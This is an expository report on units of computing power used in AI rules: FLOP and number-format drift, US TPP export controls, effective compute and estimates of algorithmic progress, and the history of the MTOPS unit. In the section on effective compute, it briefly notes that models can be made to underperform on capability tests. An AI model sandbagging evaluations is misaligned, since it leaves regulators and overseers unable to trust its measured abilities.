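# Defining stable units of computing power for AI regulation

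## What compute thresholds count, and why the count drifts

A compute threshold is a legal limit on artificial intelligence, set as an amount of computing power. Above the limit, a developer has to report to a regulator, a chip maker needs an export licence, or, under some proposed treaties, the activity becomes illegal. The European Union puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The US Commerce Department restricts exports of chips that score 4,800 or more on its own performance scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating AI this way: big training runs need equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can cut off access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

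Every compute limit has a unit, which is the measure lawmakers write it in, and a threshold, which is the number of units at which the rule starts to apply. In "10²⁵ floating-point operations", the operation is the unit and 10²⁵ is the threshold. Public debate is mostly about the threshold, even though chip designers change what the unit amounts to every couple of years without any change in the law.

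### Totals and rates

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure its speed. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that the industry still uses as its standard of comparison, runs at up to 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

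Regulators apply limits to a chip, to a cluster (many chips working together) or to a training run, the long computation that turns data into a finished model. Chip and cluster limits are speeds, while training-run limits are total amounts of computation. Converting a speed to a total requires the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent, 10,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A tenth as many chips reach the same total in just under ten months, so a limit on clusters and a limit on training runs can apply to quite different developers.

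A model's training compute total depends partly on accounting rules, and these differ between two thresholds under the EU AI Act. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises how the European Commission wants developers to add up this compute. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers count all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including the generation of synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. They leave out failed experiments, evaluation, the training of auxiliary models, and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. Chips still perform these excluded operations, so a hardware meter would give a higher figure than the legal one. For the lower threshold of 10²³, where a model starts to count as "general-purpose", the Commission counts only the computation used to update the model's parameters (the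 numbers that training adjusts).

### What a chip's rated speed leaves open

The H100's figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s applies only to 16-bit numbers. A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. Physicists want 64 bits (FP64) for simulations, while AI developers have moved from FP32 to FP16, FP8 and, recently, FP4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and data movement, so a chip can process more of them each second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, twice its 16-bit rate, but has no FP4 hardware.

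Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" rate. Since 2020 its data-centre chips have been able to skip part of the work when two of every four numbers in a block are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed. The ordinary rate, with every number processed, is called "dense". The H100's sparse 16-bit rate is 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as its dense 8-bit rate, so a reader who finds that figure in a brochure can't tell from the number alone which rate it is. Few developers train large models with the required pattern of zeros, so dense rates are a better guide to the speed they get.

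A chip also has to move data as well as do arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which is 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. At its peak 16-bit speed, the H100 has to do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips pass data to one another. On the H100 it is 450 gigabytes per second within a group of eight, less than a seventh of the memory bandwidth. Both limits help keep utilisation well below 100 percent, and they can make two chips with identical FLOP/s train the same model at different speeds.

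### The limits now in force or proposed

California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the largest models, became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives its threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the bill as saying "integer or floating-point operations", which would also count arithmetic on whole numbers.

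US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sets out the control in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (performance per square millimetre of silicon) is high enough. Exporters have to calculate TPP from the highest dense rate the manufacturer claims, regardless of utilisation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

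The bureau has since added to this control while keeping the unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must be below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the rule refers back to the earlier definition of TPP. In August 2026, the export regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile still required applicants to state an older score, adjusted peak performance, when they sought a licence for controlled computers.

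Until recently these controls covered shipments of chips but not remote access to them. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that nobody could legally have shipped to it. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap by requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, in a single data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about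 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the figure may change.

Treaty proposals vary more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four name thresholds. Three of those four limit both training runs and hardware. One, by Scher and colleagues, states its hardware limit in H100s, a step towards the "H100-equivalent", which measures other hardware by the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

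| Limit | Applies to | Unit | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training run | FLOP | 10²³ | Commission guidelines, July 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Training run | FLOP | 10²⁵ | In the Act; the same figure in April 2026 (Ansari) |
| California SB 53 | Training run | Integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ | Law since September 2025 (LegiScan) |
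| US chip control, upper tier | Chip | TPP, with performance density | 4,800; or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Text of February 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security) |
| US case-by-case review for China | Chip | TPP and memory bandwidth | Below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | Since January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security) |
| US remote-access rule | One data centre, or several linked | Aggregate TPP | 12,000,000 | Since November 2026 (Morrison Foerster) |
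| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training run | FLOP | Ban above 10²⁵ | Proposal (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Scher and colleagues | Training run; cluster | FLOP; H100s | Monitoring from 10²² and ban above 10²⁴; monitoring from 16 H100s | Proposal (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training run; cluster | FLOP; FLOP/s | Licence from 10²⁵ and ban above 10²⁷; licence from 10¹⁷ and ban above 10¹⁹ | Proposal (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
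| Aguirre | Training run; cluster | FLOP; FLOP/s | Licence from 10²⁵ and ban above 10²⁷; licence from 10¹⁸ and ban above 10²⁰ | Proposal (Koopmanschap and Barten) |

How much stricter Scher's hardware limit is than Aguirre's depends on the number format. Sixteen H100s running in 16 bits supply about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so Aguirre's licensing line is some 63 times higher. In FP8 the same chips supply twice as much, and the ratio falls to 32. Both ratios are correct, because a bare FLOP/s figure doesn't specify a format. The AI Act leaves the same ambiguity, since it defines a floating-point operation without fixing a number of bits.

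### Three chips counted twice

The effect grows with the distance between chip generations. The next table compares the H100 with its predecessor, the A100, and its successor, the B200, using Nvidia's specifications for the A100 and B200 and dense rates for all three. It rates each chip at 16 bits and in the shortest floating-point format its hardware supports. The last two columns give the number of chips in a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is the threshold for Aguirre's ban, and it was also a reporting threshold in the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

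| Chip (announced) | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | Trillion FLOP/s in shortest format | Chips for 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits | Chips for 10²⁰ FLOP/s in shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 (16 bits) | 320,500 | 320,500 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 101,100 | 50,500 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) | 44,400 | 11,100 |

At 16 bits, a B200 performs about 7 times as many operations per second as an A100. When each chip uses its shortest floating-point format, the ratio is about 29. This fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of what to count as an operation. Counting integer operations too, as the California wording does, brings the ratio back to about 7, because the A100 can perform 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second.

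The fairest column to use depends on what people do with the chips. When the A100 came out, developers trained almost everything in 16 bits. By late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, V3, largely in FP8. SemiAnalysis describes FP4 as an advantage for serving finished models, so the right-hand figures probably overstate the B200's performance in training. The realistic number lies between the columns and has been moving toward the right-hand figures.

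This also affects limits on training runs, though less obviously. The number of operations in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb for today's language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The calculation doesn't include the number format, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to FP8 still reports the same total. But the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example finish in about 15 days instead of 29, if utilisation stays the same. The same threshold therefore takes less hardware or time to reach.

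Using the wrong number format can also distort estimates based on hardware, which the Commission allows. This method multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. A developer who uses the 16-bit peak speed for a run in FP8, without adjusting the utilisation figure, will get half the true count. That error is well outside the 30 percent tolerance in the Commission's guidelines, which is reasonable for ordinary uncertainty about utilisation.

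### What "stable" means

A unit is stable if the same number of units means the same thing on different chips and in different years. FLOP/s with no stated format fails the first test because one H100 running in FP8 scores the same as two H100s running in 16 bits. It fails the second because a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equalled 320,500 of the best available chips in 2020 and can now equal 11,100 B200s.

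Some of that fall is ordinary progress, though, and a stable unit should register progress. The B200 really is about seven times as fast as the A100 at the same 16-bit arithmetic, and a unit that hid this would be useless for controlling exports. Only the remaining factor of four is drift. (How much of "the same thing" a given rule needs to preserve, whether arithmetic, training time or the abilities of the finished model, is a harder question, and the answer affects how large the drift looks.)

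A threshold can also become too low when its unit doesn't change, even if every developer keeps using 16-bit arithmetic. Ansari notes that the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, whereas the EU's threshold is fixed at 10²⁵. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier today would be a tenth of the frontier level in about 20 months, and would then cover more and more models that nobody considers exceptional. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The Act allows the Commission to update the figure but contains no formula for doing so.

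Koopmanschap and Barten, however, point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, so a treaty meant to prevent those capabilities has to lower its threshold over time. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations can therefore be too low for a regulator who wants to cover only the few largest developers and too high for one who worries about what a model can do. A better unit for counting operations wouldn't settle these disagreements about where to set the threshold.

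A regulator can distinguish a drifting unit from an aging threshold by counting the speed of one unchanged cluster under the conventions of 2020 and again under today's. If the two counts differ, the unit has drifted. If they agree but far more companies own such a cluster than before, the threshold has aged. The two problems need different remedies. Raising a cluster limit fourfold to make up for FP4 would give four times as much room to a company that still computes in 16 bits, and specifying the number format used for the count would do nothing about a frontier that doubles every six months.

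## Choosing what the unit should hold constant

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2023 with 10²⁵ operations, and a rival with better methods matches its capability in 2026 with 10²⁴. If equal units mean equal operations performed, the second run is a tenth the size of the first. If equal units mean equal AI capability reached, the two runs are the same size. Lawmakers could also choose a definition in between, where equal units mean equal useful work, such as training the same model in the same time, regardless of the chips' peak speed. Each definition suits some rules better than others.

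### Operations performed

The case for counting operations is mostly practical. A developer can calculate the total before training starts from the planned model size and amount of data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that cost rises with the number of operations, so small companies stay out of scope. They estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. The total can also be checked independently against hardware records. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), report that estimates from hardware records and those from model size and data differ by a factor of two at most.

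The drawback is that the count doesn't reflect how capable the resulting model is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities but took only 3 percent of the computation, so it would have fallen far below a threshold that BERT just exceeded.

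A miss like that matters less when a developer who crosses the threshold only has to notify someone and run tests, so operations are a reasonable unit for the first stage of model oversight. They also suit registering clusters, where the regulator wants to know who could carry out a large training run. Multiplying a cluster's peak speed by its running time gives the maximum number of operations it could perform, which better software can't increase.

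### Useful work delivered

Two clusters with the same peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s can do different amounts of useful work in the same time. If one runs at 40 percent utilisation and the other at 20 percent, the first finishes a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 2.9 days and the second in 5.8.

The government wants export controls to limit how much AI training a foreign buyer can do. A limit on peak speed could block a chip whose slow memory leaves its arithmetic units idle, and allow one with a lower rating that trains models faster. The case for a unit that measures useful work is therefore strongest for chip export limits, where misjudging a chip either loses the manufacturer a sale or gives the buyer a capability the rule was meant to deny.

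A unit based on work done requires somebody to specify the work. A chip that is fast at training one kind of model may be slow at another, and any benchmark result also depends on the software in use at the time, which the buyer can improve after delivery. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered memory traffic and interconnect bandwidth for their proposed treaty but kept them for secondary checks, because they thought such measures too complex and variable to serve as the trigger.

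Better training methods hardly affect this choice. They raise what every chip can achieve, so they cancel out when a regulator compares two chips, unless a method relies on a feature that only newer chips have. An adjustment for algorithms therefore belongs, if anywhere, in rules about models.

### Capability reached

Researchers make that adjustment with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

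Efficiency equals 1 in the base year. In a later year, it is the computation needed to get a result with base-year methods divided by the computation needed to get the same result with that year's methods. If methods in 2026 are ten times as efficient as in 2023, a run of 10²⁴ physical FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, it is gᵗ after t years.

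Effective compute appeals for model oversight because regulators worry about the finished model's abilities, and a threshold in effective compute would keep covering the same abilities even as methods improve. But regulators need a way to measure "the same result". Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between two measures. Test loss, a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, improves smoothly with computation but is remote from real-world harm. Capability tests are closer to the harm, but their scores can jump unpredictably. Developers can also make a model underperform on such tests. And no score is available until the model exists, so a threshold in effective compute can't reliably trigger a duty that applies before training.

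Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators shouldn't use effective compute yet, though they think a standardised version could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. They consider it better suited to companies, which have the necessary data about their own models. They cite safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024, where effective compute can help a company decide when during training to test a model. Even a company's figures can be rough. For example, Anthropic's policy puts gains from post-training (further training after a model's main run) at 3× a year, which Epoch AI notes is an "informal estimate" with no reasoning behind it.

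### What 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 corresponds to in 2026

To use the formula, a regulator needs a value for algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates vary widely. The usual reference point is Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstruct a rate of about 2.1× a year for the same period. At the high end is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an estimate between these two. The table applies each rate for three years, extrapolating each beyond its data.

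| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Gain over three years | FLOP in 2026 equal to 10²⁵ in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of past language models | 3× | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, main result | 6× | 216 | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature | 10× | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²² |
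| MIRI, median | Trend lines at each capability level | 16× | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Same lines, subjective weights | 60× | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

On the low estimate, the 10,000 H100s that needed 29 days for 10²⁵ FLOP could match the result in about three days in 2026. On the high estimate, a single H100 could match it in less than a day and a half. The high estimate isn't believable for a model of GPT-4's class, and MIRI doesn't predict it. MIRI's overall expectation for the following year is 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. A steep trend over a couple of years needn't continue for a third. Still, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 23,000, and a regulator would have to pick a number in that range.

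Sparse data explains part of the gap. The MIRI method takes a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, so the estimates can be wildly off. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. Statistical models are less vulnerable to such distortions but need assumptions, for instance that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× a year from three different analyses.

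The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the main run on a large body of text. MIRI included post-training and measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the computation needed to reach an already achieved level of performance falls. Later models can be trained on the output of a stronger model, as DistilBERT was, and their totals usually leave out the computation behind the stronger model. Some of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from this omission. The European Commission's rules count the computation used to generate synthetic data, so part of that apparent gain would be recorded as physical FLOP instead.

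Agreement between estimates can mislead for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, cites three that imply halving times of six to eight months: the Ho figure, a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3× figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the 3× figure comes from the falling price of running finished models, so it can't corroborate a rate for training them.

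Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the value of an innovation can depend on scale. They trained small models, of up to 29 million parameters, and removed innovations one at a time to see how much each had contributed. Most contributed less than 2×, and together they contributed less than 10×. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to the Transformer design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one, and by extrapolation to 352× at 2023 training budgets.

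If that is right, efficiency depends on the size of the run and the older method chosen for comparison, as well as on the year. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but has a constant 2× advantage over ordinary Transformers. For a regulator using 2023 as the base year, the sensible comparison is the Transformer. The gain since then could therefore be a one-off doubling, which would make 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 correspond to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, well above any figure in the table.

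Adopting that figure would not be safe either, because the study ran no experiments on data quality or post-training, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of recent progress. The study also extrapolates from runs below 10¹⁸ FLOP up to 10²³. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval of 2× to 50× a year probably reflects the current state of knowledge fairly. Over three years, that interval compounds to between 8× and 125,000×.

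### Whether compute tracks risk well enough

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) comes close to rejecting compute thresholds altogether because of this uncertainty. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a hard-coded number to work. Small models routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) restates the case and adds that a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which leaves the training total unchanged.

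The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure size in parameters and not in training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much training compute as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as much data, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Hooker's points about prediction and about computation after training don't depend on these comparisons and remain valid.

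Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They argue that it only has to work as a first filter, identifying models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations then determine what the developer must do. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

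The strength of this defence depends on what happens after the filter. The EU AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above 10²⁵ poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it based on its capabilities or impact, so both kinds of error can be corrected. A treaty that bans all training above 10²⁵ has no second stage, so Hooker's objection applies to it almost in full. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

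Newer evidence has weakened one part of the 2024 defence. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent in the large-model cases they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that post-training took roughly 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length.

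### Picking out the leaders

Erben and colleagues propose using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, largely giving up on tying the threshold to a level of capability. They therefore want the EU threshold raised to 10²⁶. Part of the reason is regulators' workload. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had uncertainty ranges spanning 25 to 2,007 models, and no regulator could examine anywhere near the upper figure in depth.

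Ranking models against their contemporaries also makes the dispute over algorithmic progress less important. If the leading developers all use similar methods, multiplying every total by the same efficiency factor leaves the order unchanged, so the regulator doesn't need to know the factor. A ranking by physical FLOP is less reliable when one developer's methods are much better than everyone else's. Epoch AI calls the assumption that laboratories have equally good software "clearly false", so the ranking will sometimes miss a model that belongs near the top.

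The JRC study also assumes that training compute grows faster than algorithms improve, and warns that its approach would have problems if that reversed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year. That is faster than the 2.1× and 3× estimates of algorithmic progress but only half of Epoch AI's own best guess of 10×, so the reversal may already have happened. Even then, a ranking of this year's models would still work, but developers far down the list would soon acquire abilities that only the leaders had a year or two earlier. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave those models to other parts of the law, which is acceptable if the aim is early warning but much less so if it is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

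Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures in place of compute alone. Like the top 20, it defines "large" relative to other models. But a percentile covers more models as the industry releases more, while a top 20 keeps the regulator's workload constant.

### Moving the threshold or adjusting the unit

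A regulator who wants the threshold to track capability can divide it by the efficiency factor or multiply each developer's compute count by that factor. The two methods are equivalent if every developer gets the same factor. With a factor of 27, for example, effective compute exceeds 10²⁵ exactly when physical compute exceeds 3.7 × 10²³.

A law can schedule a falling threshold in ordinary FLOP, which would adjust as automatically as a unit with the efficiency factor built in. Neither would have to wait for officials to update a fixed figure. Building in the factor would add something new only if each developer had its own, because the threshold could then cover a company with unusually good methods but modest hardware. That would require testing the finished model and disclosing trade secrets, and it would give the company a reason to understate its efficiency. The EU can cover the same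 company more easily through its power to designate models by capability.

Adjusting the unit also means that every past total would change each time researchers revised the efficiency factor. A developer halfway through a lawful run could then exceed the limit without having changed its plans. These revisions could be large because estimates of the factor vary widely. With a physical unit, past totals stay valid, and the uncertain judgement about efficiency becomes part of setting the threshold, where people can see it and argue about it.

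The threshold may also need to move for reasons other than algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress sets only the fastest pace at which a regulator might need to lower it. Better defences, or evidence that models of a certain size are harmless, are reasons to lower it more slowly or to raise it. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also take "increased hardware efficiency" into account. Cheaper chips don't change what 10²⁵ operations can produce, but they let more developers afford them, which might justify a higher threshold to spare small developers.

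These aims can lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a threshold starts at 10²⁵ operations in 2023. If it rose with frontier training compute at 5× a year, it would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026. If it instead tracked the compute needed for a fixed capability, falling 3× a year, it would drop to 3.7 × 10²³, about 3,400 times lower than the first. Building an efficiency factor into the unit would lock the law into the second approach, while a unit that counts physical operations is compatible with both.

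Al Ramiah and colleagues want the threshold to fall but keep FLOP as the unit. An expert panel would revise the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less computation than the previous best. The panel would use effective compute to help set the new threshold, while developers would continue to report unadjusted FLOP.

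## Two earlier export-control units: MTOPS and Weighted TeraFLOPS

Export officials had to choose between counting operations and measuring useful work long before AI chips existed. From August 1991 to April 2006, the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Since then it has rated them in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). Both times, the aim was to stop certain countries from getting computers that could help design weapons, without blocking ordinary sales.

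By design, exporters calculate both scores from a computer's specifications, without running a program on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and a single number. These requirements are sensible, but they largely rule out measuring how a computer performs in practice.

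### Calculating an MTOPS score

The formula for calculating MTOPS, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), takes up about five pages of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001). It applies to "computing elements", which are usually single arithmetic units rather than whole chips.

The exporter first finds the rate R at which each element works. For floating-point arithmetic:

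R = the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply)

Here t is the time per operation in microseconds, so R is in millions of operations per second. If an element performs several identical operations in one clock cycle, t is the cycle time divided by the number of operations. For an element that handles only whole numbers, R is a third of its addition rate.

The exporter then adjusts the rate for word length, the number of bits in each number, to get the element's theoretical performance (TP):

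TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length in bits)/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit, 1/2 for 16-bit and 5/12 for 8-bit. The exporter repeats this step for every word length the element supports and keeps the highest result.

The last step combines the elements, from fastest to slowest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

The coefficient C is 0.75 for elements that share memory, so each element after the first adds three-quarters of its own score.

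Suppose a hypothetical processor has a 1 GHz clock, so each cycle lasts 0.001 microseconds. It has one floating-point adder and one floating-point multiplier, which can work at the same time. In each cycle, each can perform either one 64-bit operation or two 32-bit operations. Under the regulations, the adder and multiplier are separate elements that share memory.

| Step | With 64-bit numbers | With 32-bit numbers |
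|---|---|---|
| Time per operation, t | 0.001 microseconds | 0.0005 microseconds |
| Rate, R | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Word-length adjustment, L | 1 | 2/3 |
| Score of each element, TP | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Score of the processor, TP + 0.75 × TP | 1,750 | 2,333 |

The processor's official score is the higher one, 2,333 MTOPS, but a physicist who needs 64-bit precision gets no benefit from the extra third. The score rises because halving the word length doubles the number of operations the hardware performs, while the adjustment reduces the value of each operation by only a third.

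Four of these processors sharing one memory have eight elements, and they score 1,333 × (1 + 7 × 0.75), or about 8,300 MTOPS. That is 3.6 times the score of one processor. For machines whose processors have separate memories, the coefficients also depend on the size of the machine and the speed of its links:

| Position of the element | Coefficient C |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
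| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| Beyond the 256th | 0.30 × k |

The factor k is the element's total link speed divided by 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1. So the formula did include interconnect bandwidth, but only up to that speed. By 2001 that figure was badly out of date. The same list set its national-security limit for equipment that connects computers at 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than 60 times as high. The k factor also didn't apply to the 2nd to 12th elements if they scored more than 50 MTOPS, as the invented processor's elements easily do.

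The rules also barred exporters from adding up the scores of computers connected by a local area network. A thousand of the invented processors in separate machines on an office network therefore counted as 2,333 MTOPS each.

### The auditors' findings in 2000

In August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit for exports to countries such as Russia and China to 28,000 MTOPS. Four months later Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published *Export Controls* (2000), a report on the whole system. It called the system ineffective and said government and industry experts now agreed that MTOPS was outdated and invalid as a basis for licensing.

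GAO complained that the score depended heavily, "if not exclusively", on a processor's clock rate. This is slightly overstated, since a chip that performed more operations per cycle also got a higher score. GAO also said that the score ignored memory access times and interconnection methods. The formula had no term for the time a processor spends waiting for its memory, and its only allowance for interconnects, the factor k, stopped rising at 20 megabytes per second. Two processors could therefore have the same score even if one spent much more of its time idle.

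The best estimate of the resulting error came from a December 1997 meeting of officials, manufacturers and academics, convened by the Defense Department. They concluded that a delivered system's performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two, because designs varied so much, and that the gap might grow. They still thought the unit worked well enough for a single processor. By 2000 the experts GAO consulted no longer thought so, mainly because newer designs depended on moving data quickly inside the machine. GAO did no testing of its own, so the factor of two is expert judgement and may have been too low by the time the report came out.

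An error of that size also made it harder to say what a limit would prevent. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments listed 172 military applications that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The study warned that the scores were only rough indicators, because a problem that ran on one machine might not run on every machine with a higher score and might run on some with lower scores.

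Clusters were a bigger problem than inaccurate scores. The Commerce Department's technical advisers reported in 1999 that people had built clusters of readily available computers performing at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit set the following year. The individual machines didn't need a licence. An Indian research centre had such a cluster, and Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the expertise to build them was available worldwide, including in China.

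The 70,000 figure is a doubtful measure of useful work. GAO pointed out that multiplying one machine's score by the number of processors leaves out the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that such clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. They were also laborious to run without a manufacturer's software, though Livermore thought this would matter less in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour. Some problems can't be split among many machines at all, so a limit on single computers could still work for those.

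Even a more accurate formula for single computers would have left clusters uncontrolled, because buyers could combine as many machines below the limit as they could afford.

### Three replacements and the objections to them

The Commerce Department's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which included industry and government members, had already looked at three alternatives to MTOPS. GAO described them in an appendix.

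The simplest alternative to MTOPS was to count processors. A computer with eight or more, for instance, might need a licence regardless of their speed. Manufacturers would no longer have to calculate a score for every product, and officials wouldn't have to change the rule whenever chips improved. But committee members said a processor count was no better than MTOPS as a guide to performance. The industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and unusually powerful single processors would need exceptions.

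This unit is convenient, but its main weakness is that the computing power of eight processors grows with every generation of chips. The treaty proposal that sets its hardware limit at 16 H100s avoids this problem by naming a particular chip, but someone then has to decide how many H100s any other chip is equivalent to.

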